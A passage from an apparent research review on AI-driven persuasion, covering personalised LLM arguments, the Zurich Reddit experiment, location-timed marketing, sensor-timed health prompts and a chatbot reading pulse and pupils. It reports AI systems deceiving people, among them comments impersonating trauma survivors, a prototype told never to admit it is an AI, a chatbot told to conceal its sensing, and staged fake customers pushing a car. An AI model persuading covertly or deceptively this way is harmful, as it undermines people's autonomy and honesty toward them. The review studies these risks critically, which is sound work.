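Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. In both groups, the gap between the ratings for the assistant's favourite and its last choice moved about 27 points in the assistant's direction. The assistant was therefore influential even without the profile. The profile changed the order of people's choices but did not detectably change how likely they said they were to act on them. The study does not show how much money people would have moved.

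### Evidence that it adds little

The largest experiments are about politics, and in them personalisation has only a small extra effect. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models that argued for assigned positions on 707 issues with adults in the UK. Conversations without personalisation moved participants' agreement by 8.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about a twentieth of that effect.

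The researchers tried several ways of personalising. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. More elaborate methods used this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant to train the model, or to train a second model that selected its replies. No method increased persuasion by more than one point in any study. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction.

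Reports often give the size of this project as 76,977 people. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this figure adds up the participants with complete results in three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). Anyone who joined two of the studies would be counted twice, so the number of different people may be lower. There were more than 91,000 conversations.

Smaller political experiments could easily miss an effect of less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 participants). Some people read a generic message, while others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs or had a six-turn conversation. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and tailoring was not clearly better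 than the generic message. The design could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so the result rules out a large advantage in that setting but is compatible with the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

Yazan and colleagues found in an experiment that tailoring made an assistant less persuasive. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and the assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but the tailored version said it would use the participant's background to explain them, then drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied the assistant's warmth by adding praise and emojis.

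The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone weakened this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, and warmth alone weakened it by about as much. An assistant that was both tailored and warm was roughly as effective as the neutral one, but not more so. But the assistants did not detectably differ in their effect on decisions. With each one, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

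### Why the results differ

| Study | Facts used for tailoring | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, values or politics | Mostly messages written for a different type of person | Higher ratings; no detectable effect on spending or donations in the preregistered study |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the facts | 48.7% higher odds of agreement, not statistically significant |
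| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | Same evidence without the profile | Reconsideration rose from 35.0% to 59.2% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with demographics | Models without personalisation | 0.43 points more persuasion |
| Argyle and colleagues | Personal traits and beliefs | One generic message | No clear advantage |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies and hobbies | Same arguments without the background | Less persuasion when the tone was neutral; no detectable effect on decisions |

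Part of the disagreement comes from which message the matched one is compared with. If extraverts prefer an extraverted ad to an introverted one, the first may have attracted them or the second may have put them off. Only a comparison with a good generic ad can show which happened. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in the second study but not the first, while messages personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than both in both studies. Much of the apparent benefit of matching could therefore come from the poor performance of mismatched messages.

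Some well-known experiments had no untailored comparison. Yazan and colleagues point to one in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. All the conversations were personalised, so the experiment could not show what personalisation contributed. They also describe political experiments in which personalisation first looked like the most effective strategy. When the researchers ran another experiment with an unpersonalised group, they found no significant difference.

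The profile's contents probably matter even more. Income and family circumstances affect how much risk an investor can afford, so Rahman and colleagues' assistant could use them to give people reasons. A hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, and the analogies in Yazan and colleagues' study made answers about 21 words longer without adding to the argument. The researchers suggest that this padding may have diluted the arguments and that the tailoring may have signalled an intention to persuade. Both experiments used GPT-5.4, so the underlying model probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

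This could also explain some of the weak political results. A person's age or ethnicity may be a poor guide to which argument on housing would convince them. Two critics of an earlier study of demographic tailoring similarly argued that personality and moral values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their study did not prove personalisation ineffective and said its results might be "a lower bound". The later experiments in *Science* tested that possibility with richer information, including people's own reasons for their views, and the effect was still less than a point.

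Weak prior opinions may leave more room for tailoring. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 with a profile clearly beat human opponents on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions. On topics where they held strong opinions, its estimated advantage was still positive, but very uncertain and not statistically significant. The three stocks were also close enough that participants could change their minds without giving up a conviction. But tailoring did not help with the fictional flood barrier, even though nobody had a prior opinion about it, apparently because the personal details were irrelevant.

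The studies also measure different outcomes, so a rise of 24 percentage points in the share of people who reconsidered cannot be compared directly with a 0.43-point movement in average agreement. A ranking changes even when someone swaps two options they rate almost equally, whereas an agreement scale measures how far their opinion moves.

Pooling studies has not yet resolved the dispute, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly used personalisation. For political argument, the best estimate is still the one from *Science*, half a point or less. The stock experiment suggests that the effect may be much larger for personal decisions, where the facts in a profile can bear directly on the choice, but the experiment needs to be replicated.

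### Choices and ratings of the assistant

Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the assistant's response quality, correctness, intelligence and likeability, their trust in its performance and morals, and their willingness to use it again. The profile had no detectable effect on any of these seven ratings, even though it changed people's rankings. A study of 240 people could miss small changes in opinion, but a company that looked only at satisfaction scores would probably not have noticed the extra influence.

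Participants noticed the tailoring. On a seven-point scale, they scored the advice 5.57 for how personal it seemed with the profile and 3.39 without it, and those who received tailored advice also reported that it influenced their decisions more. They did not know that the researchers had chosen the assistant's ranking before the conversation began, and a label saying "personalised for you" would not have revealed this. The concealment was present in both groups, and on the hidden-influence view of manipulation it matters more than the personal details.

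People who initially disagreed most with the assistant moved furthest towards its position, though they judged its advice less correct. They also had the most room to move, so the larger shift does not show that disagreement made them easier to influence. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment experience appeared more susceptible.

Ratings can also change when decisions do not. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of assistants that adapt to hidden bodily signals, describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy during appeals for charity but did not consistently change donations. In the flood experiment, tailoring affected confidence in the experts but not the final decision. An evaluation therefore has to measure separately whether an assistant seems trustworthy, whether it changes an opinion and whether it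 changes a choice.

### The Reddit experiment

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in these studies, had not agreed to take part in research. They posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. For some comments, one language model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their posting history, and another model used those guesses to write a reply.

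This experiment was closer to what a sensing assistant might do than a questionnaire study is, because the system inferred its profile from behaviour. The researchers' draft reported that personalised comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, so the profile appeared to add almost nothing. Both figures were several times the rate for ordinary users, but that comparison is hard to interpret because some of the AI comments invented personal experience. One account posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

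The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and its users had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it only after they had collected the data. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. In their instructions to the model, the researchers also falsely stated that users had given informed consent. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

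The researchers argued that only a realistic test could reveal the risk. Realism has scientific value, since paid participants may read more patiently than people scrolling through a forum. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers, told them that some commenters might be AI systems, and explained the details afterwards. They also did not need to impersonate trauma survivors to find out whether a profile improves an argument.

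### From written profiles to live surroundings

Profile experiments are useful evidence about one part of what a context-aware assistant could do. They show that personal facts can influence a choice when they are relevant to it, and that irrelevant or mistaken ones can weaken a message. They also show that an assistant can be persuasive without any profile, so removing all personal data from it would not eliminate its influence.

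These experiments provide much less evidence about the surroundings themselves. A profile doesn't change during the day, so they cannot show what happens when an assistant chooses when to make its argument. Participants also supplied most of the facts themselves, presumably accurately. An assistant that mistakes a colleague for a partner might do worse than one that makes no guess, as the badly targeted donation appeals did. Most participants had only one session with an unfamiliar chatbot, and many had just filled in the questionnaire it drew on, whereas someone who wears an assistant every day may have forgotten what information it has.

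In nearly all the chatbot studies, the assistant could use the conversation as context, so even without a profile it could respond to a participant's objections. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model, a difference several times the benefit of personalisation. The conversation and the message also differed in length and in how much engagement they required, so responsiveness may not explain the whole gap. The small benefit of a profile was in addition to any benefit from what the model had already learned from the person's replies.

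The political experiments found no large gain from richer profiles, so live sensing is not necessarily more powerful just because it collects more data. But the 0.43-point figure should not be applied to a wearable assistant, since a fact such as "she is standing in front of the shelf" may bear on a purchase far more directly than her age bears on tax policy. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run those experiments, notes in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long political conversations outside a study. People already talk to a wearable assistant for other reasons, so a sponsor would not have to persuade them to start.

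To isolate the effect of live context, researchers would have to give every participant the same assistant, profile and influence objective, and randomly vary whether the assistant could sense the situation. A third group could receive plausible but false information about their surroundings. If false information worked as well as the truth, the benefit would come from seeming personal. If only accurate information worked, researchers would still need to find out whether it helped the assistant give better reasons or choose a moment when people were less able to judge those reasons.

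## Choosing the moment, the place and the company

In the supermarket, the assistant told a tired wearer that the pizza Ana liked was in the next aisle. The same sentence would have had little effect at breakfast, or in an office with no shop nearby. Here, the wearer was already looking at food, and the pizza was only a few steps away, so the suggestion was easy to notice and follow. Because they were tired, they were less likely to compare prices or remember what was in the fridge. Ana's presence made sharing the pizza appealing, and also made the suggestion slightly awkward to turn down.

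Convenience is a reason to buy something, but tiredness isn't. Free time and company can either help or harm a person's judgment. A passenger with ten idle minutes may read an offer more carefully than they would at work, or may buy out of boredom. A friend may point out that the product is overpriced, or may be someone the user wants to please. If sales rise at a particular moment, it may be because the offer was useful to people then, or because they were least able to weigh it.

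The gain from sending a message in situation *x* is:

Δ(x) = P(acts | message, x) − P(acts | no message, x)

P is the probability that the person does what the message asks. A seller who looks only at sales will choose the situation with the largest Δ, regardless of why it is large. To find out why, an experimenter has to vary the offer as well as the moment. For example, a test of the late-night offer would vary both the price and the hour.

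The closest measurements come from phone marketing experiments, mostly in the 2010s. Mobile operators and app makers knew roughly where their customers were and sent them short, fixed texts or coupons. The messages were not interactive, so the experiments show what effect place and timing can have without a persuasive assistant.

### Crowded trains and commutes

For *Mobile Ad Effectiveness* (2016), Andrews, Luo and colleagues worked with a mobile operator that could estimate how full a subway train was by counting the active phones on it. The operator texted advertisements to 14,972 passengers. The product was an alert for missed calls, according to the team's post for SERVSIG (2016), a network of service researchers. When there were fewer than two people per square metre, 2.1% of recipients bought it, compared with 4.3% when there were five.

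Passengers on crowded trains were therefore about twice as likely to buy (4.3 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 2.05). Crowding was associated with only 2.2 extra buyers per hundred messages, and nearly 96 of every hundred people on the crowded trains still did not buy, so it made little difference to what any one passenger was likely to do. At that rate, though, a million texts would bring 22,000 extra sales, which is worthwhile for an operator that can send them at almost no cost.

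The operator chose recipients at random but did not control who rode crowded trains, and people who travel at rush hour may differ from those who travel at eleven in the morning. The result held after the researchers adjusted for time of day, day of the week, phone habits and other factors. It also held when they looked at unexpected delays, which fill a train for reasons unrelated to who is on it. This makes a real effect of crowding more plausible, but delays also make people late and bored, so they do not isolate the effect of the crowd itself.

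Missed-call alerts are no more useful on a full train than on an empty one, so convenience is a poor explanation for the effect of crowding. Andrews and colleagues instead propose "mobile immersion", in which people squeezed against strangers turn to their phones and notice what arrives there. Follow-up surveys supported this. Passengers who notice an offer might consider it carefully or accept it as a relief from the crowd, and the purchase rates don't show which. The effect may be confined to places with little else to do. In INFORMS's *In a maddening subway crowd* (2016), one of the researchers cautions that people in a crowded restaurant or stadium may focus on the food, their companions or the game instead.

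Ghose, Andrews and colleagues say in *Commuters in Crowded Subway Trains Are More Likely to Respond* that crowding can predict responses better than a passenger's demographics or past behaviour. If so, knowing that someone is on a packed train may be more useful to an advertiser than knowing their age, though crowding does not necessarily cause the responses it predicts.

*Seizing the Commuting Moment* reports on 14,741 coupons sent to 9,928 users of public transport apps. Commuters were about three times as likely as other users to redeem them. The ratio alone does not show how many extra coupons were redeemed, since it could reflect redemption rates of 3% against 1% or 30% against 10%. The researchers also observed who was commuting rather than assigning people to commute, and regular travellers may simply have more uses for a coupon along their route.

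The researchers attribute the difference to stress and suggest that marketers concentrate on rush hours, when commuting stress is relatively high. Commuters also responded better to coupons that expired soon, while other users preferred longer ones. If the stress explanation is right, the seller is picking the hour because people are under strain, as with the late-night offer. This timing is much less objectionable if commuters respond because they have time to fill.

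### Nearby shops and paths through a mall

Location can make an offer more useful because a nearby shop takes less effort to reach. *Predicting Mobile Advertising Response Using Consumer Colocation Networks* (Zubcsek, Katona and Sarvary, 2017) describes earlier research in which distance mattered only for same-day offers. Next-day coupons worked better for people further away. *Increasing the Effectiveness of Mobile Advertising by Using Contextual Information* (Andrews, 2017) notes that people need enough time to get to the shop, although too much time may lower the response. This pattern is consistent with people fitting offers into their plans.

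A person's path can reveal more than their position. Someone walking steadily past clothes shops towards the food court is probably hungry, while someone circling the same floor is probably browsing. *Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns* (Ghose, Li and Liu, 2019) tested coupons chosen according to shoppers' movements in a large mall over 14 days in June 2014, and collected 83,370 responses. The experiment is especially relevant to context-aware assistants because it randomised the targeting method. Path-based targeting made people more likely to redeem a coupon, quicker to do so and willing to spend more than the other methods did. According to a later review of the field, shoppers reported these redemptions in a survey.

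Some of the benefit came from making the current trip more efficient, but the coupons also changed where people shopped later. They raised the mall's revenue less at weekends and among shoppers exploring several kinds of product. Ghose and colleagues conclude that very precise targeting can reduce impulse buying by people who are still exploring. A coupon that sends such a shopper straight to one shop may keep them from visiting others. Better knowledge of the situation therefore doesn't always help a seller exploit a weak moment.

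The places people go also reveal their lasting tastes. Zubcsek and colleagues followed 217 phone users for about three months while an operator sent them coupons regardless of where they were. People who turned up in the same places at about the same time tended to respond to the same kinds of coupon, even after the researchers accounted for referrals between them. Predictions of who would redeem a coupon improved by 19% when they included this information. The finding is a correlation, and location here is part of a profile. An assistant that senses where its user is to help in the moment also collects that profile.

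Retailers have also used location to reach customers near a competitor. *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons* randomised prices at two rival cinemas and found that each could profit from offering discounts to people near the other. The advantage shrank when the rival did the same. Such poaching can benefit customers, who get cheaper tickets.

### Messages that arrive unasked

An assistant can wait for a question or speak first. Marketers call these approaches "pull" and "push". *Mobile Push vs. Pull Targeting and Geo-Conquesting* reports an experiment comparing the two among 184,324 members of a European loyalty programme who had agreed to notifications and location tracking. When a member came within 100 metres of a rival's supermarket, the programme issued a coupon worth 5% of the bill in loyalty points. Members assigned to the push group saw it on their lock screen, while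 those in the pull group had to open the app to find it. A smaller group received no coupon.

In the push group, 34.8% redeemed the coupon, compared with 32.8% in the pull group. That is a relative increase of 6%, or two extra redemptions per hundred people. The difference on the crowded trains was almost the same in absolute terms, 2.2 per hundred, but it sounds much larger when described as "twice as likely".

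The notification had an effect only in the first three days. The effect was smaller for people who had already used the app that day and larger in areas with many grocery stores. The researchers argue that the notification mainly saved people the trouble of looking. The coupon itself raised spending. Over four weeks, people without one spent an average of €76.60, compared with €80.60 in the pull group and €79.90 in the push group. The difference between the push and pull groups was not significant, so announcing the coupon did not raise spending further.

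Everyone was near a rival's shop, so the experiment cannot show whether that location helped. It also compared two silent forms of delivery. A voice in the ear is harder to overlook than a message on a lock screen, so a proactive message from an assistant might have a larger effect. It might also annoy people enough that they switch it off.

### Shopping with other people

In a second mall experiment in 2015, Ghose, Li and Liu used GPS traces to detect who was shopping with whom. *Nudging Mobile Customers with Real-Time Social Dynamics* (2020) reports that people in groups were on average 1.5 times as responsive to promotions as people shopping alone, and that groups of three were more responsive than pairs. The experiment randomised promotions but not who shopped together, so being in a group may not have caused the difference. For example, friends who meet at a mall on a free afternoon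 may be readier to spend than someone who has come to replace a kettle.

Darvasi and Spann (2018), in *The Effect of Joint Consumption on Mobile Coupon Redemptions*, avoided this problem by randomising the terms of the offer. Some cinema coupons were valid only for a group. This restriction increased redemptions by about as much as raising the discount from €1 to €3, even though recipients had to find someone to go with, and it made distance from the cinema matter less. A group coupon gives people an excuse to see their friends and leads them to recruit customers for the cinema, without the cinema needing to know who they are with.

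How close-knit a group is may matter too. *Role of group cohesiveness in targeted mobile promotions* (2021) used records of people's locations over time to estimate the strength of their social ties. People in close-knit groups preferred offers at shorter notice than people in looser groups, perhaps because close friends can change their plans more easily.

None of these studies measured pressure, so they can't show whether the dinner guest in the charity appeal would make a donation more likely, or whether the donor would regret it. A film is more enjoyable with friends, so responding to a group offer can be sensible. To detect pressure, researchers would need to compare what people choose when a companion can see their choice with what they choose when the companion can't.

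| What differed | Assigned at random? | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding on the train | No | 4.3% bought, against 2.1% | Andrews and colleagues |
| Being a commuter | No | About 3 times as likely to redeem | *Seizing the Commuting Moment* |
| Using a shopper's path to choose coupons | Yes | More and faster redemptions | Ghose and colleagues |
| A notification as well as a coupon in the app | Yes | 34.8% redeemed, against 32.8% | *Mobile Push vs. Pull Targeting and Geo-Conquesting* |
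| Shopping alone or in a group | No | Groups 1.5 times as responsive | Ghose and colleagues |
| A coupon valid only for groups | Yes | Similar to €2 more discount | Darvasi and Spann |

The doubling, the tripling and the factor of 1.5 all come from situations people were already in. These ratios may overstate what a seller could achieve by waiting for the right moment, because part of each could reflect the kind of person who tends to be in that situation.

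### Health prompts timed by sensors

Health researchers have tested timing more rigorously, with phones and watches that encourage people to move. They call these systems "just-in-time adaptive interventions". In a micro-randomised trial, the software decides at random, several times a day, whether to send a prompt. The researchers estimate Δ directly by comparing what people do after prompted and unprompted moments.

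HeartSteps, an early trial of this kind, followed 37 adults for 42 days. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, participants themselves chose the times when suggestions could arrive, up to five a day. The system used data from a wearable tracker and other sources to tailor the wording, and it sent nothing if the person was already walking.

At the start of the trial, a suggestion to walk or to break up a long period of sitting increased steps over the next half hour by 66%, or 167 steps. The effect then faded, and the average increase over the whole trial was only 14%, or 35 steps, which was not statistically significant. Suggestions to walk added an average of 59 steps, less than a minute's walking, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. A later analysis left out ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with the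 app.

A much larger trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026), found no effect on walking. It followed 287 people with high blood pressure over six months and 187,517 decision points. Participants received about one prompt a day, tailored to the hour, the day and, for activity prompts, the weather. Activity prompts multiplied the step count in the following hour by 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04). An exploratory analysis found that prompts about salt nearly doubled use of the app within an hour, but these prompts did not increase the number of low-salt foods people reported choosing over the next day.

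In another trial, with 108 heart patients, texts increased steps in the next hour by 17% among Fitbit users during the first 30 days, according to *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Among Apple Watch users the increase was 10% and not significant. Time of day, day of the week and use of the patient's name made no consistent difference. But patients had again chosen the hours, so the trial did not compare good moments with very bad ones. *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation* found that by six months the wider programme of texts and an app had not improved how far patients could walk in six minutes.

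Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, reviewed 37 studies. The four randomised trials with enough data to combine showed an average increase of 534 steps a day, with a confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. Their results varied so much that the average means little. Of the seven micro-randomised trials, four found an immediate benefit and three did not. The label "just in time" fits some of these systems only loosely, since 13 of the 37 studies sent messages at fixed times and only nine relied purely on events to trigger them.

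Comparisons with simpler apps are the most informative, because they show what the sensing adds. In a Dutch trial of 176 adults, the adaptive app did no better than a step counter. A much smaller Dutch trial found no significant advantage over reminders sent at random times. The best result for sensing came from 58 office workers in Qatar, who took a break from sitting after 53.2% of context-aware messages but only 19.9% of static ones, although the researchers did not assign the groups at random. Research on mental health has produced results similar to those of the Dutch trials. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* found that such prompts worked better than no treatment but not significantly better than other interventions.

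Involving a companion may help more than careful scheduling. Yang and colleagues describe a micro-randomised trial with couples who lived together, in which triggered messages added about 11 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day for the person who received them. *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples* notes that earlier just-in-time systems had addressed people only as individuals.

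These trials give reason to doubt claims that a well-timed message is irresistible. Their participants had volunteered, wore the sensors and mostly wanted to be healthier, yet the prompts often had little effect. But walking takes effort and has to be repeated, while a purchase can take one tap, so a seller may need to find only one receptive moment. A system built to sell might also look for moments of weakness, which the trials had no reason to do.

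### Language models in daily life

No published study appears to have given a language model a persuasive goal and live knowledge of a person's location, activity and companions in daily life. The nearest persuasion experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, used bodily signals instead. Other studies include some of these elements. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), 54 people answered a short survey and then received a motivational message each day for four weeks. In some conditions, a language model wrote the message. The system relied on participants to report their context and choose when the message should arrive.

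*ProAgent* (2025) used live sensor data to offer help without being asked. The 20 people who rated the results were generally positive, and some comments suggested that the system reduced the effort of making decisions. Nine in ten had never used a proactive assistant before, so novelty may have helped. The study measured satisfaction, which can stay the same while an assistant changes people's choices, as the investment experiment with tailored advice showed. If the assistant had already picked a sponsor's product, the sponsor would also want people to put less effort into the decision.

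Language models may be good at writing such prompts. In a study included by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote activity messages for three fictional heart patients. Its messages scored higher than those written by health professionals for appropriateness and expected effectiveness, but no patient received them.

Mirai, a prototype from MIT and the National University of Singapore, combines most of these abilities and speaks in a clone of the wearer's own voice. Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2025, *Mirai*) designed it to help people keep to their own goals. A camera takes five pictures a second. The software discards blurred and repeated ones, and GPT-4o describes the rest in a sentence or two. A second model checks whether the scene is relevant to the wearer's goal. If the scene has changed enough, Mirai may speak, preferably when nobody else is talking. Its instructions call for the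 first person and include the line "Never say you are an AI assistant."

In one scenario for Mirai, the wearer reaches for a soda and hears their own voice say, "My body deserves better than this." When they turn to a chocolate bar, the voice recommends the apples for "real energy, no crash". In another, the voice helps a hesitant employee argue for a promotion while the boss is listening. Wearers choose the goal and know where the voice comes from, so Mirai resembles the assistant whose user asked it to nag them about takeaways. However, while "no crash" is a reason to prefer an apple, hearing it in one's own voice adds no further reason. If wearers are persuaded mainly by the voice, it would be equally effective with a worse recommendation.

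The scenarios are illustrations. Fang and colleagues measured only the system's delay, which averaged under a second across 100 interactions, excluding network delays. They did not test whether Mirai changes what people eat or how they work, what regularly hearing an idealised version of oneself does to a person's sense of who they are, or whether people stop responding to it. The last question is pressing because HeartSteps' suggestions lost much of their effect within six weeks.

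## Adjusting influence to the person's reactions

HeartSteps kept sending suggestions while their effect on walking faded. A system with a sales target could detect that a suggestion had failed and try a different one. This is a feedback loop, in which each attempt at influence is adjusted to the person's reaction to the last. The adjustment can happen within a conversation, over weeks as an assistant learns what works on its user, or when a company trains a model on the reactions of many users. Researchers have studied the last case, training, most closely, though mostly with simulated people.

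### The thermostat and the four steps

In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg calls the danger of such loops the "AI Manipulation Problem" and bases the thermostat comparison on control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with guiding a system towards a chosen goal. The comparison puts a person in the place of a house heated under a thermostat's control. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it turns on the heating and keeps checking the temperature until the room reaches 20.

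| Part of the loop | Heating | Assistant with a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 degrees | An influence objective, such as buying a certain car |
| System under control | House | User |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Microphone, camera, eye tracker, pulse sensor |
| Controller | Thermostat | Generative AI model |
| Action | More or less heat | The next remark or image |

The assistant then works in four steps:

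1. It tries to influence the user.
2. It detects the user's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics to that reaction.
4. It repeats the first three steps to get closer to the objective.

Rosenberg admits that adjusting to a person's reactions is ordinarily called conversation, and that good salespeople do it all the time. The argument for worrying more about machines is that they may detect signs people miss, such as very brief facial expressions or small changes in pupil size, and that a platform can record which arguments worked on each customer.

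These arguments are about what such a system could do, and Rosenberg reports no measurements of one. A person is also harder to control than the temperature of a house, because a sales pitch can put a customer off, while heating always warms a room. A pulse sensor gives only indirect evidence of what someone believes, whereas a thermometer directly measures what the thermostat controls. But the controller doesn't need to identify the user's emotions. If users whose pupils widen tend to buy, the system can use that pattern without determining whether they are excited or anxious.

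In VentureBeat's *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes but daily whispers*, Rosenberg argues that a wearable assistant is more like a prosthetic than a tool. A tool amplifies a person's effort and leaves them in control, as a bicycle does when it turns pedalling into speed. A wearable assistant also responds to what the person does, but its output influences what they think next. In an essay from January 2026, Rosenberg adds that it may then be hard to tell whether the user, the assistant or the company behind it is in control.

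The distinction is not that sharp, since bathroom scales also react to their user and affect what the user does next. An assistant that nags someone about takeaways at their own request responds to them just as closely as one that sells them pizza. The feedback loop may make influence stronger, but whether the influence is manipulative depends more on who set the objective and which tactics the assistant uses. Rosenberg partly accepts this, since the essay's proposed ban on feedback loops would exempt some that users ask for.

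### The couple in the coffeehouse

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) gives the fullest example. A man who wants a new car is sitting in a coffeehouse, wearing glasses that can add lifelike computer-generated images to what he sees. A sponsor has paid the company that runs the glasses for the right to target him. The system tracks his gaze, waits until he looks away and places a simulated couple at a nearby table, where he takes them for customers.

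The couple start with small talk. When the man smiles slightly at a joke or his pupils contract at a provocative remark, the system infers that he is listening. The couple then mention how happy they are with a car they have just bought. He pays closer attention when they discuss the engine, so they talk more about performance. His attention drifts when they mention the sound system, so they drop the subject. He never speaks to them and doesn't know that they are reacting to his face and body.

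The couple in Rosenberg's example are fake, so the man would be deceived even if they were reading from a fixed script. The feedback loop adjusts the deception to suit him. An experimenter would have to compare the responsive couple with a scripted one to find out how much the loop contributes. The example doesn't show how many more cars the responsive couple would sell.

Convincing simulated people are also difficult to produce. Rosenberg cites research from the early 1990s in which a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could stop people from accepting a virtual object as part of a real scene. Most glasses on sale today could not show a lifelike couple sitting at a table. But adjusting to a person's reactions requires only a voice and a microphone. An assistant in an earbud could mention a car's sound system, hear a bored "mm" and move on to the engine. Chatbots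 already adjust to what people say, so the question is whether signals from the body make sensing assistants any more persuasive.

### A chatbot that could read pulse and pupils

*Sensed but Not Told*, by Xiaoyan Wei and colleagues at Adelaide University (2026), tested this in virtual reality. Twenty-four people each had four spoken conversations, lasting six to eight minutes each, with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. They wore a headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each participant chose four topics on which they had a clear opinion, and the chatbot argued the opposite in replies of at most two sentences.

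In two of the conversations, the chatbot received a summary after every turn of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied between its message and the participant's reply, along with the resting average for each. The chatbot also had instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone accordingly and never mention these signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset in all four conversations, so they could not tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was receiving their data.

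Participants first had one conversation with sensing and one without, not knowing that the chatbot could use their signals. The researchers then told them that it could, and the participants had one more conversation of each kind.

Before this disclosure, participants rated the sensing chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 and the other chatbot's at 2.33, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Sensing therefore raised the chatbot's average rating from rather unpersuasive to just below the middle of the scale.

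Participants also rated their agreement with each opinion before and after the conversation. Across the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. Movement was about twice as common with sensing. The paper's odds ratio of 3.20 describes the same gap but does not mean that people were three times as likely to move. On average, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

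When the chatbot had the signals, on average 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing. Its conversations were also slightly shorter. It may have seemed more persuasive simply because it made more assertions and asked fewer questions.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions, because the chatbot always received them together. A pilot study varied them separately. Four researchers, who did not know which replies came from which version, judged whether the chatbot had adapted to a person's emotions. They judged that it had 99.6% of the time when it had both the signals and an instruction to use them, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, 2.8% when it had only the signals and 7.1% when it had neither. The combination clearly changed the replies, but the pilot did not test whether the changes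 were persuasive or whether the chatbot had read anyone's emotions correctly.

If the chatbot were just as persuasive when given the same instructions and another participant's pulse, accurate sensing would not explain the effect. A rule against collecting heart rates would then do little about a chatbot that had only learned to sound more certain.

After disclosure, sensing's advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant (−0.11 to 0.78). Ratings of both versions also fell, by an estimated 1.57 points between the second and third conversations rather than gradually over the session. This would fit with people becoming warier once they knew about the sensing. But disclosure always came halfway through, since people cannot go back to not knowing, so something else about the second half may explain the drop. Telling a random half of the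 participants at the start would separate the two explanations.

The study found no matching drop in how much opinions shifted after disclosure. With only 24 participants, it could easily have missed one, but people may have trusted the chatbot's arguments less and still been influenced by them. Disclosure also did not show participants what the chatbot was doing. One knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

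The researchers recruited participants through university channels and measured their opinions immediately after each conversation. The result is early evidence that a chatbot can be more persuasive for a few minutes when it has access to bodily signals and instructions to use them. It doesn't show that people would buy something or still hold the new opinion a week later.

### Learning what works on one person

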